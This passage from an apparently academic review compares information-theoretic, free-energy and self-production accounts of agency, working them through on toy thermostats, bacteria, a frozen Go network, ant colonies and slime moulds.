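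This reverses McGregor and colleagues' result that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal. It also fits badly with the idea that agents act for reasons. If a woman's beliefs and desires fully explain why she took an umbrella, and S includes all of them, then there would be no choice left to measure. She would pass the test only if some of her behaviour had nothing to do with her reasons, or if the observer had left some of those reasons out of S.

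In practice, observers always leave out some information about the system. Hafez and colleagues, for example, sort continuous measurements into bins to calculate entropies. If a deterministic controller responds differently to two states in the same bin, its behaviour looks like choice. With finer bins, the apparent choice might disappear.

Their experiments do support a more practical use for these quantities. They disturbed the runner in eight ways, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. A monitor that tracked P, ΔH and the two parts of ΔH detected 89% of the disturbances, while one that tracked the runner's reward detected 44%. The information-based monitor was also more than four times as fast. A change in the relationship between actions and results can be detectable before performance suffers, and an engineer can use this without deciding whether the runner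 is an agent.

### Systems that change their own rule

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, make a more modest proposal. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, since the best poker player at the table can still lose to bad luck. They look instead at how a system transforms its inputs, and distinguish three classes:

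- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, so past inputs affect the response, but the rule for combining past and present is fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own activity.

A Class III system uses a rule T to turn an input I into an output R = T(I) + noise, and then replaces T with a new rule G(T, R). Kagan and colleagues hold that every agent must belong to Class III, but not that every Class III system is an agent.

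They simulated one device of each class. The Class I device was a "thermostatic switch" that multiplied its input by one of two fixed numbers. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before. The Class III device was a memristor that also adjusted its sensitivity according to its average recent activity. When they fed each device a regular wave and plotted output against input, the switch traced two straight lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which is a sign of memory, and the adaptive one traced a loop that slowly drifted.

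The simulations show that these plots can separate three devices whose designs the researchers already knew. They don't test whether Class III is necessary for agency, because none of the devices is an uncontroversial agent. The switch isn't much of a thermostat either, since it alternated between its two settings on a timer, whatever the input. (The paper also lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which work the same way, in Class II.)

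The boundary between memory and a change of rule is also unclear. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because fixed equations govern how its resistance changes. Fixed equations also govern the adaptive memristor's sensitivity, so if we count that sensitivity as part of its memory, it too follows a fixed rule and drops to Class II. Kenton and colleagues' test also depended on what the modeller labelled a mechanism, but it required a system to adapt because of the effects of its actions. Under Kagan and colleagues' scheme, a device that becomes less sensitive after a burst of activity can reach Class III even if its output affects nothing outside it.

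### Success, failure and accident

Suppose a ball flies to the left or right of a goal at random. One goalkeeper always dives towards it and saves some shots, while another always dives away from it and saves none. Each goalkeeper's dive carries 1 bit of information about the ball's direction. Both also have the same options and the same influence over whether the ball goes in, so they get the same scores for empowerment and effect.

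Refining the entropies will not fix this, because every quantity stays the same if we swap the labels "goal" and "save" throughout the record. MacDermott and colleagues could fix the same fault in their measure by adding a minus sign for doing worse than chance, but only because they started from a utility function, which is needed to define "worse".

Accidents cause a similar problem. Davidson's climber loses his grip because his intention unnerves him. If he had let go deliberately, the intention would have carried just as much information about the movement of his hand, and the movement would have had the same effect on the rope. An observer might tell the two cases apart by changing the situation, for instance by giving the climber a last-moment reason to hold on and seeing whether his grip tightens. But to choose that experiment and interpret the result, she has to consider what he is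 trying to do.

An information-based account can't distinguish success from failure without a standard for which outcomes are better. That standard might be the system's own survival, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), which counts only the information a system needs to stay in existence.

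## Does an agent have to use information to stay in existence?

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information about the environment semantic, or meaningful, if a system needs it to go on existing. Their example is a bird that hides food for the winter and has to remember where the food is. If someone moved many such birds to randomly chosen forests, their memories would be as detailed as before but would no longer match their surroundings, and more of the birds would die.

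### Scrambling what a system knows

Their method needs a number for how far a system still exists, which they call its viability. They mostly use negative entropy. If X is the system's state at some later time τ, then

V = −H(X) = Σ p(x) log p(x).

They choose entropy because matter can be dead in far more ways than it can be alive. They cite one estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms is a living *E. coli*. If a system's entropy is high, its probability is spread over so many arrangements that little of it can fall on the living ones. For example, if there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, 2¹⁰ of them are viable, and the entropy is 91 bits, the probability that the system is viable is at most about (100 − 91)/(100 − 10) = 0.1.

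Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, though, since a bird frozen solid also has low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that their measure doesn't distinguish a human from a rhinoceros. The probability of being in a viable state would be a more natural measure, but nobody can list the viable states of even a bacterium.

The test then compares two histories:

1. Choose a system, an environment, a length of time τ, and the probabilities p(x, y) of their joint states at the start.
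2. Let them interact until τ and calculate the system's viability.
3. Return to the start and replace p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). Every state of the system and of the environment is as common as before, but neither now carries information about the other.
4. Let them interact again, and subtract the new viability from the old. The difference is the value of the information.

Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble to dust within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. A hurricane's information also has little value, because hurricanes moved to other places with warm sea and cool air will be in much the same condition an hour later. This is true even though a hurricane seems more like an organism than a rock does, since it lasts only while energy flows through it from warm sea to cold air. The birds' information has a high value over a year, so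 the test separates birds from hurricanes, whereas measures of persistence do not.

Suppose a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits that don't affect its survival. Scrambling all of it wouldn't show which information mattered, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble it partially, by making some states of the environment indistinguishable to the system. For each amount of information that remains, they find the highest viability the system can still reach, and plot these values as an information/viability curve. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount that can remain without changing viability, which is 1 bit in this example.

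Their worked model has five places in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and an agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. That knowledge is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent moves towards the food and eats once it is within one place of it. If the agent goes five steps without eating, it dies, and death adds 100 bits of entropy.

When the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to know which one. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle, which have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. This takes 0.4 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) = 1.37 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also model an agent that moves away from the food.

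| | Moves towards food | Moves away from food |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the food, in bits | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Semantic information, in bits | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Value of the information, in bits of viability | 22.1 | −13.7 |
| Value per bit of information | 9.5 | −5.9 |

The last row compares the value of the information with the minimum work needed to acquire it. Acquiring a bit takes at least as much work as lowering the system's entropy by one bit, so the value of the first agent's information is 9.5 times the minimum work. Most of the 22.1-bit value comes from the modellers' choice to assign 100 bits to death. If they had assigned 200, the value would have nearly doubled, but the amount of semantic information would still have been 1.37 bits.

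The birds and both model agents have *stored* semantic information, which is present at the start. A bacterium that measures its surroundings as it swims also has *observed* semantic information. To identify it, Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the initial information unchanged and scramble what the system learns at each step, which they measure by the transfer entropy I(X′; Y | X). This is the same quantity as Krakauer and colleagues' nC.

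They suggest defining autonomous agency by semantic information, so that a system with more of it is more of an agent, but they leave open which measure to use. If we measure the amount of information, the agent that starves itself is as much an agent as the one that eats. Measuring the information's value instead distinguishes them, because survival provides the standard of success that was missing for the two goalkeepers.

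Things that do nothing can also have stored information. Suppose a museum keeps its sugar sculptures in dry rooms and an equal number of bronze ones in damp rooms. A sculpture's material then carries 1 bit about its room, and scrambling that bit would put half the sugar sculptures in damp rooms, where they would dissolve. The sculptures therefore have nearly as much semantic information as the food-seeker, although the curator chose their rooms. Observed semantic information looks like a better measure of agency because the sculptures have none, as they get no new information from the rooms, but a weathervane does have some. It offers little resistance because it turns with the wind, and a gale might snap it if it turned at random. Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude the weathervane because the wind turns it.

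### Who decides that survival is the goal?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to defining meaningful information by a utility function. News about tomorrow's share prices is useful to a trader who wants to make money, but if a scientist merely assigned the trader that goal, the information has meaning for the scientist and not for the trader. Yet they say the scientist also chooses the viability function. They defend this by saying that viability has to be defined for every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that nearly any goal requires a system to go on existing. They also hope that researchers could one day derive viability from the states that a system and its environment tend to settle into.

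Some later work makes a stronger claim. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, say that it emerges from an agent's own dynamics. But Sowinski and colleagues also chose their measure of viability, a simulated animal's expected lifetime, because it seemed the obvious one.

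Using one viability function for every system prevents an observer from inventing a goal to suit a twitching robot, but it doesn't make survival the system's own goal. The dynamics show which states last, not that the system *ought* to stay in them, and a rock has lasting states too. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, avoids choosing a viability function by counting information as semantic if erasing it changes the system's future at all. This test applies to any system, but it drops the standard that distinguished the agent that eats from the one that starves.

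### What later models found

Sowinski and colleagues simulated a forager on a plain where food appears at random. It senses food within a distance R, turns towards it, and collects any food within a smaller distance r. They added noise η to its sense of direction, so its heading could be off by any angle up to 180° × η. Each sighting of food gives it log₂(1/η) bits of information about the food's direction.

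They ran 10,000 simulated lives at each of 200 noise levels. The average lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached

η = (1/π) arcsin(r/R),

and then it fell steeply. If r is half of R, this threshold is 1/6, which means errors of up to 30° and 2.58 bits per sighting. With any more noise, the forager sometimes misses food at the edge of its range, and with less noise the extra accuracy is mostly wasted. The threshold didn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it was the same for four different ways of searching.

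Bartlett and colleagues report similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisy-World, a model planet whose daisies help regulate its temperature. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the framework to the planet's whole biosphere. These models show that researchers can calculate semantic information, but they don't test whether having it makes something an agent. Sowinski and colleagues, for example, built their forager to seek food and decided in advance what would count as its death.

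In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) prove a more general result for a simple controller with a sensor and an actuator. If challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and can affect the output only through the controller, then the controller needs some information about them to succeed. But they also construct two controllers with identical information profiles, one of which succeeds while the other fails.

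### The salmon and the chess program

A Pacific salmon finds its home river by smell, spawns there and dies. Suppose it would have lived longer if it had never found the river. Its information about the river then has negative value, like that of the agent that walks away from food. The salmon still counts as an agent over shorter periods, in which it uses information to feed and to escape seals. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert call behaviour like its return to the river pathological, even though nothing has gone wrong with the salmon and the return is one of the most purposeful things it ever does.

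One reply is to count reproduction as well as survival. Bartlett and colleagues include both among an organism's intrinsic goals, and they treat the "fitness value of information" as a special kind of semantic information. For example, suppose wet and dry years are equally common and a plant comes in two forms, one suited to each. Only the form that suits the year leaves offspring, four for each plant. Without a forecast, the population grows fastest by producing half of each form, and it doubles every year. With a perfect forecast, it quadruples every year. Its growth rate rises from log₂ 2 = 1 to log₂ 4 = 2, and this gain of 1 bit equals the information in the forecast.

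By this standard, the salmon's information is valuable to the population rather than to the salmon. To say that the salmon itself has both goals, surviving and reproducing, we need a utility function to decide how many offspring are worth how much life. Counting offspring also doesn't account for a man who drowns while using his knowledge of the currents to save a stranger.

The chess program has the opposite problem. If we scramble its information about its opponent's moves, it plays badly but continues to exist, so it has no semantic information. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) similarly holds that when a system is in no danger of falling apart, its information processing "carries no existential stake". This is close to Jonas's objection to the torpedo. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could also accept that the program doesn't qualify, since they set out to define autonomous agency and the program might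 be an agent of another kind.

But suppose the program's owner starts deleting programs that lose. Information about the opponent now helps the program to survive, although its code hasn't changed. The reverse can happen to Sowinski and colleagues' forager. As its speed approaches a certain limit, it runs into so much food by accident that it becomes practically immortal even with a useless sensor. Its information hardly affects its survival, though it still turns towards food. The same is largely true of a zoo animal that keepers feed by hand.

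As a possible solution, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest looking for the starting conditions under which a system's information would be most valuable. The zoo animal could then count as an agent because of how it would fare in the wild, but the chess program could also count as one because of how it would fare with the strict owner.

### Does everything that lasts have beliefs?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses his free energy principle to argue that if a thing stays distinct from its surroundings over time, we can describe it as inferring what those surroundings are like. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, put this informally as "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence".

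The argument relies on **Markov blankets**, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about networks of probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains them with a house alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour who hears the alarm will phone. Her call is evidence of movement, but it adds nothing if we already know whether there was a burglar, a cat, a surge and an alarm. Those four variables are the Markov blanket of movement, because once we know them, nothing else in the model gives us more information about it.

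Friston uses such blankets to define physical things. A thing has internal states μ and a blanket b, and everything else is external states η, such that

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

The blanket consists of sensory states, which the internal states don't directly influence, and active states, which the external states don't directly influence. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be the states of its surface, and the active states might be the states of the filaments just beneath it.

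For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over what is outside. Friston pairs the two and reads the internal state as a belief in that distribution. The state C that our thermostat enters after a "cold" reading, for example, again stands for a 90% belief that the room is cold. Free energy is

F = −ln p(μ, b) + D[q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | μ, b)],

where q is the belief that the internal state stands for and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is large when the thing is in an unusual state, and the second when its belief differs from the real probabilities. If C stood for a 70% belief, the second term would be 0.15 nats. According to the principle, the internal and active states of a lasting thing change, on average, as if to reduce F.

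This gives a system one privileged set of beliefs and preferences, whereas McGregor and colleagues allow many. On Friston's reading, the real statistics determine the belief, and the system prefers the conditions it usually experiences. This makes the attribution much less arbitrary, but it leaves little room for a system to want something it rarely gets. It also resembles the trivial utility function, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does.

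Critics therefore complain that the principle admits too much. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, candles and power grids may all fit its descriptions. Its defenders reply that it is a theory of things in general, and that only some things resemble agents. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, distinguish inert things, which have no active states, from active ones. They reserve "apparent autonomy or agency" for what they call strange things, whose actions affect their internal states only through their senses. A strange thing therefore has to infer its own actions as well as what is outside it.

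This excludes stones, but it may still include too much. An electronic thermostat's switch affects its circuits only by changing the temperature that its sensor measures, so the thermostat seems to have the required causal structure. Friston and colleagues also require a strange thing to be large enough for random fluctuations not to matter, but this is unlikely to exclude a thermostat.

Other critics argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examine Friston's original 2013 argument and some later versions. They show that the literature uses two definitions of a blanket, one based on which states directly influence which and the other on the statistical independence in the equation above, and that either can hold without the other. They also give a counterexample, in which both definitions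 hold, to the step that rewrites the system's motion as a reduction of free energy. The step becomes true if the belief may depend on the blanket as well as on the internal states, but then it is trivial, because one can define the belief to be the correct distribution.

Friston and colleagues accept several of these observations but say that none of them defeats the principle. They reply that it applies only where both definitions hold, and that early papers didn't make this explicit. They also accept that the belief may differ from the real probabilities by any amount, and treat such cases as approximate inference. This reply narrows where the principle applies but also loosens what it requires, since an "approximate" belief can now be badly wrong.

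A similar exchange concerns whether blankets are common. Raja and colleagues argued that some interesting systems have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that a system with enough variables almost certainly has a blanket, but the result it relies on allows "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. If blankets are that common, having one tells us less about whether a system is an agent. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) agrees with another group of critics that the usual version of the principle is uninformative about certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time will do better.

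Bruineberg and colleagues raise the more basic problem that Pearl's blankets are part of a model, whereas Friston's are supposed to be physical boundaries. Suppose we add the motion detector to the model of the house, between the movement and the alarm, with power surges still affecting only the alarm. The detector then replaces both the alarm and the surge in the blanket of movement, even though the house hasn't changed. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that treating a blanket as the real edge of an organism requires philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't provide.

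Some supporters of the principle are working on part of this problem. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) acknowledges that most of the literature specifies the blanket in advance, and proposes algorithms that find moving blankets in data. These algorithms could help with things like gliders, but they only find objects, and an observer would still have to work out which objects are agents.

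### Does an agent have to make itself?

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains that an autopoietic system continually makes its own components, whereas something external makes and organises the parts of a clock, robot or computer. López-Díaz and Gershenson base a theory of agency on this difference. They write that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep returning to some state, but a user or designer gives the thermostat its purpose, while a cell's parts serve the cell that makes them.

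López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that self-production makes a system autonomous, but that an agent must also anticipate, adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. They criticise Barandiaran and colleagues for equating agency with robust goal-directedness, which seems unfair, since that account also requires a system to generate its own norm. The two accounts really differ over whether agency requires anticipation, and López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their experimental signs of anticipation as provisional.

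Requiring an agent to make its own parts deals with several of the awkward cases. It rules out the sculptures, the weathervane and the chess program, however strict the program's owner is, but not the zoo animal, even though its keepers feed it. The salmon is still a problem, because spawning destroys the organisation that its parts are supposed to serve.

The condition also separates systems that choose in the same way. A person and a program may both move a rook to prevent checkmate, and the person's metabolism doesn't explain why the move was right. Someone who shares Jonas's view would answer that only the person has anything to gain from winning. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't think an internal purpose is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. A robot that could rebuild its own parts and plan for its own repair might meet both of their conditions.

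## How do the accounts classify the same thermostat and other disputed cases?

The papers mostly test these accounts on their own examples, which makes the verdicts hard to compare. A toy room with a heater is simple enough to analyze under every account. The figures below come from applying the papers' formulas to the room by hand and do not appear in any of the papers.

### Three heaters in one room

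At each step the room starts out cold or hot, with equal chances. It ends the step comfortable if the heater is on in a cold room or off in a hot one. An observer watches three devices: a thermostat with a perfect sensor, a heater that is stuck on, and a heater set by a coin flip at each step. Each runs for 20 steps, ten cold and ten hot. The coin-flip heater happens to be on in half of the cold steps and half of the hot ones.

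| Measure | Thermostat | Stuck heater | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely optimal for some goal | Yes | Yes | No |
| P(agent), goals "comfort" and "warmth" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| P(agent), goal "comfort" only | 0.85 | 0.00003 | 0.66 |
| Goal-directedness towards comfort, nats per decision | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the action, given the reading, in bits | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of the sensor to the room, in bits of viability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
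| Value of the sensor to the box on the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes its rule if a cooler replaces the heater | No | No | No |

The first row follows from McGregor and colleagues' theorem that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal for any goal. The obvious goal is comfort for the thermostat and warmth (as much heat as possible) for the stuck heater. The coin-flipper is optimal only when the result of the flip doesn't affect how well the goal is met.

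For the agents-and-devices test, suppose a device has one probability of heating a cold room and another of heating a hot one, and that all values of each are equally likely beforehand. If the heater was on m times and off n times in one kind of room, the formula of Orseau and colleagues gives that part of the record a probability of m! n! / (m + n + 1)!. For the whole record, this comes to

thermostat or stuck heater: (10! 0! / 11!)² = (1/11)² = 1/121

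coin-flipper: (5! 5! / 11!)² = (1/2,772)² = 1/7,683,984.

An agent takes the best action for its goal except when it makes a mistake, and all error rates are equally likely beforehand. If it takes the best action k times out of 20, the record has a probability of 1/(21 × C(20, k)), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of 20. So

right 20 times: 1/21

right 10 times: 1/(21 × 184,756) = 1/3,879,876.

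If comfort and warmth are equally likely goals, the thermostat's record has a probability of about ½ × 1/21 = 1/42 under the agent hypothesis, since the goal of warmth contributes almost nothing. P(agent) is then (1/42) / (1/42 + 1/121) = 0.74. The stuck heater gets the same score because its record fits the goal of warmth. The coin-flipper is right ten times under either goal and scores 0.66.

Removing warmth from the list of goals lowers the stuck heater's score from 0.74 to 0.00003, although neither the heater nor its record has changed. An observer who considers only comfort as a possible goal will be almost certain the heater is a device, while one who also considers warmth will lean towards calling it an agent.

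The coin-flipper's 0.66 isn't evidence of a goal either. Its record takes 21.9 bits to encode on the agent hypothesis and 22.9 bits on the device hypothesis, but only 20 bits as a series of fair coin flips. The agent hypothesis gives a shorter encoding than the device hypothesis because it requires estimating one error rate rather than two probabilities.

That difference also explains the 0.74. If the thermostat and the stuck heater keep behaving as they have for 200 steps, P(agent) rises to 0.96 for both. But suppose a device instead follows one of four equally likely rules (heat when cold, heat when hot, always heat or never heat) and, like the agents, makes mistakes at a single unknown rate. With both goals on the list, P(agent) is then exactly 0.5 for all three heaters, no matter how long we observe them. Orseau and colleagues expected this when they placed the thermostat "on the knife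 edge" between the two kinds of description.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the thermostat the maximum score, ln 2 = 0.69 nats, when the goal is comfort. The other two heaters are right half the time, so the goal of comfort predicts their behaviour no better than chance. With warmth as the goal, the stuck heater scores 0.69 and the thermostat scores 0.

Hafez and colleagues require an agent to have some choice, meaning that its state doesn't fully determine its action. Only the coin-flipper qualifies. The thermostat also fails their requirement that actions have an effect. Once we know the reading, we know what the heater will do, so also knowing the heater's state doesn't help us predict whether the room will be comfortable, even though the heater makes it comfortable.

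If noise makes the thermostat's switch do the wrong thing on 5% of steps, its goal-directedness falls from 1 bit to 0.71 bits (0.49 nats), and the uncertainty about its action, the measure of choice, rises from 0 to 0.29 bits. The two add up to 1 bit if the switch errs equally often when the room is cold and when it is hot, so one can rise only if the other falls.

### The room or the box?

The test in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* depends on where the system ends. Take the system to be the room, and record only whether it is comfortable. With the thermostat working it always is, so its entropy is 0. If we scramble the readings, it is comfortable half the time and its entropy is 1 bit, so the sensor is worth 1 bit of viability. (If we also distinguish too cold from too hot, the sensor is worth 1.5 bits.)

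If the system is just the box on the wall, scrambled readings make it heat at the wrong times but don't make it more likely to break, so the information is worth nothing to the box. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a similar case, in which an artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin, and its measurements keep the patient alive rather than the device.

Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. Kenton and colleagues see a related gap in this definition, because it fits the room and its thermostat together well but doesn't specify which part is the agent and which is the environment.

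None of the three devices passes their own test, because none changes its rule when a cooler replaces the heater. Kagan and colleagues exclude even a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold, because it still processes information in one fixed way.

A fourth heater, a thermostat wired backwards so that it heats only hot rooms, exposes a fault that three of the measures share. Its room is never comfortable, yet it scores 0.69 nats towards comfort on MacDermott and colleagues' unsigned measure, the same as the working thermostat. It scores 0.85 on the agents-and-devices test with comfort as the only goal, because an agent that has two options and always picks the wrong one is perfectly predictable. The third measure uses entropy, which is 0 because the room is always uncomfortable, so the sensor is again worth 1 bit.

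Adding a minus sign would repair the first measure. Limiting the error rate to 50% would repair the second, and using a viability function that counts how often the room is comfortable would repair the third. All three repairs require someone to say which outcomes count as success.

### Verdicts on other cases

In the next table, a dagger (†) marks a verdict that an author states, either for the case itself or for a class that includes it. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions. The wall-follower is the triangle from Orseau and colleagues' grid, and the lookup table is Block's machine full of stored conversations. Goal-directedness has no column because it has no value until someone chooses a goal or a target.

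| Case | Intentional stance | Maximises some utility | Agents-and-devices test | Adaptation test | Uses information to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | Yes† | Device† | No | Hardly† |
| Rock blocking a pipe | No | Yes† | Perhaps an agent† | No† | Hardly |
| Hurricane | No | Yes† | Device | No | Hardly† |
| Bacterium | Yes, weakly | Yes† | Borderline | Not on its own | Yes† |
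| Wall-follower | No | Yes† | Device† | No | No |
| Frozen Go network | Yes† | Yes† | Agent† | No† | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes† | Agent | No | No |
| Person with Allais choices | Yes† | Not over money† | Agent | Yes† | Yes† |
| Ant colony | Yes | Yes† | Depends on the rival rules | Not on its own | Yes |
| Firm | Yes | Yes† | Depends on the rival rules | Yes† | Yes |

The expected-utility definition counts the stone as an agent, because utilities may depend on whole histories, but it doesn't count the person as one if her outcomes are sums of money. The other accounts mostly agree that the person is an agent and the stone is not, but they disagree about the cases in between.

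### The bacterium

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when food is becoming more plentiful, so on average it drifts towards the food. This rule is about as short as the description "it wants food", which puts the bacterium near the thermostat on the agents-and-devices test.

Because the bacterium turns at random, it is not uniquely optimal among all possible policies. The random turns also give it "choice" in Hafez and colleagues' sense, but a coin-flipping heater has that too. The bacterium might be better understood as a system with very little memory that is doing as well as such a system can, like the forgetful driver who tosses a coin at each exit.

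Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat the bacterium as a clear case of an agent. They contrast it with Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a liquid heated from below. The currents last as long as heat keeps flowing and need no information about their surroundings, whereas a bacterium has to keep sensing where its food is. They also imagine a mutant bacterium that swims away from food. Its information has negative value, as does that of their model agent that starves itself.

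Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account ignores where the bacterium came from. A rival theory, teleosemantics, holds that a signal has meaning for an organism if evolution favoured the organism's response because the signal used to accompany something useful. A frog snaps at small black spots because catching flies helped its ancestors, so a black spot means a fly. It is unclear what this theory implies about a bacterium built from scratch in a laboratory, even if it swims towards food just as an evolved one does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count this against the theory, and their objection seems right for a definition of agency, since the two bacteria would do the same things for the same immediate reasons.

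The bacterium does worse on the adaptation test. Suppose an experimenter replaces the food with a chemical that triggers the same sensors but provides no nourishment. A bacterium that keeps swimming towards the chemical has not changed its rule, so, taken alone, it fails, as the thermostat did. Over many generations, mutants that ignore the chemical might take over. The bacterium together with its evolution would then pass, just as the thermostat passes together with its designers. The two tests give different results because one depends on whether the bacterium's information helps it where it lives now, and the other on what it would do if that information stopped helping.

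Colonies of bacteria can look more like agents than single cells do. Hallgren describes how they resist antibiotics: some cells go dormant and outlast the drug, others carry burdensome resistance genes and share them with their neighbours, and resistant cells often sit at the edge, where they shield the rest. This resembles a military strategy, but evolutionary biologists can model it with cells that follow simple rules, where the types that do well become more common. Such a model can also predict that cells which benefit from their neighbours' protection without sharing the burden will spread, even if this weakens the colony, whereas assuming that the colony wants to survive would predict the opposite.

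### The frozen Go network

AlphaGo's policy network, which rates the possible moves in a position, counts as an agent for Orseau and colleagues because its goal has a much shorter description than its weights.

That advantage doesn't last. Suppose a typical position has 250 legal moves, so that encoding a move by guessing at random takes about 8 bits, and an observer who looks for winning moves can encode the network's actual choices at 1 bit each, saving 7 bits per move. If the network has a million weights of 16 bits each, listing them takes 16 million bits but predicts every move exactly. The description that uses the goal is shorter for the first 16 million moves. After that the list of weights is shorter, because the network has particular habits that can't be predicted from its goal. At 100 moves per game, this would take 160,000 games, which a computer could play. The network would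 count as an agent only until we had seen enough moves to make the list of weights the shorter description.

By Kenton and colleagues' test, the frozen network is not an agent unless we include its training. If the rules of go changed so that the player with *less* territory won, the network would go on surrounding territory and losing until engineers retrained it. If it had learned only by copying human games, retraining would help only after the humans had changed how they played, so the adapting system would have to include those humans too.

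The network might still have a goal, to surround territory rather than to win, since that goal predicts its play under both sets of rules. We could test this by changing how stones surround territory, for instance by joining the left and right edges of the board. A frozen network that had never seen such a board would probably play badly on it too.

Hafez and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about frozen policies. They froze the programs that controlled their simulated runner before measuring them, and still concluded that such programs have agency, though not intelligence. Their formal conditions make the Go network's status depend on a minor setting. The network fails them if it always plays its top-rated move, because it then has no choice, but passes if it picks moves at random in proportion to their ratings. It is hard to see why the second version should be the agent when it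 will usually play worse.

### Slime moulds, ant colonies and firms

If someone ranks her options by a fixed utility function, adding a worse option can't change her choice between the ones she already had. A person who prefers coffee to tea shouldn't switch to tea when the café starts selling hot water. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Slime moulds break this rule. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, a slime mould's preference between foods changes when more foods are on offer, as people's preferences sometimes do. Colonies of *Temnothorax* ants follow the rule when choosing a new nest, at least in some situations, but single ants don't. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites evidence that worse "decoy" nests and an excess of options can mislead an individual but not a colony.

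By this standard, the colony is a better candidate for an agent than the ant, the slime mould or many people. But the colony may be consistent only because no ant compares two nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. If 80% of visiting ants accept nest A, 40% accept nest B, and each ant at a nest brings one visitor per round, the number of ants grows by a factor of 1.8 per round at A and 1.4 at B. Starting from equal numbers, A has 3.5 times as many ants as B after five rounds. A third, worse nest has no effect on how ants judge A or B, so it can't act as a decoy.

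This model reproduces the colonies' choices and is a strong rival to the explanation that the colony wants the best nest, but it doesn't prove that the colony isn't choosing. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that starlings also seem to choose between foods without comparing them in a separate step, and few people would deny that a starling is an agent. The paper also reports growing evidence that single ants can compare nests, but cautions that ants rarely decide alone, so tests on isolated workers may be a poor guide to their behavior in a colony.

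Single ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, as we might expect from someone weighing them up, but colonies take less time. We can use a goal and some beliefs to predict which nest a colony will choose without predicting that it will move faster when the nests are similar. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own framework, and suspect that explaining a system's delays and errors requires an account of how it processes information.

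The evidence on slime moulds is also mixed. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, defines a decision as selecting an option based on features the chooser can perceive, without assuming a particular mechanism. It notes that simply moving towards or away from a stimulus could produce most of the slime mould's choices between two options. In one exception, an experiment let the slime mould connect two foods by a short or a long route around a ring. It took the short route in rings of different sizes, apparently responding to the ratio of the lengths.

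*Decision-making without a brain* adds that slime moulds can anticipate regular events and that they use their own slime to detect and avoid places they have already explored. According to Hallgren, cognitive science predicts that a slime mould only reacts to present conditions, and these findings count against that prediction. The slime mould therefore has a kind of memory that our thermostat lacks, but its choices are less consistent than the thermostat's.

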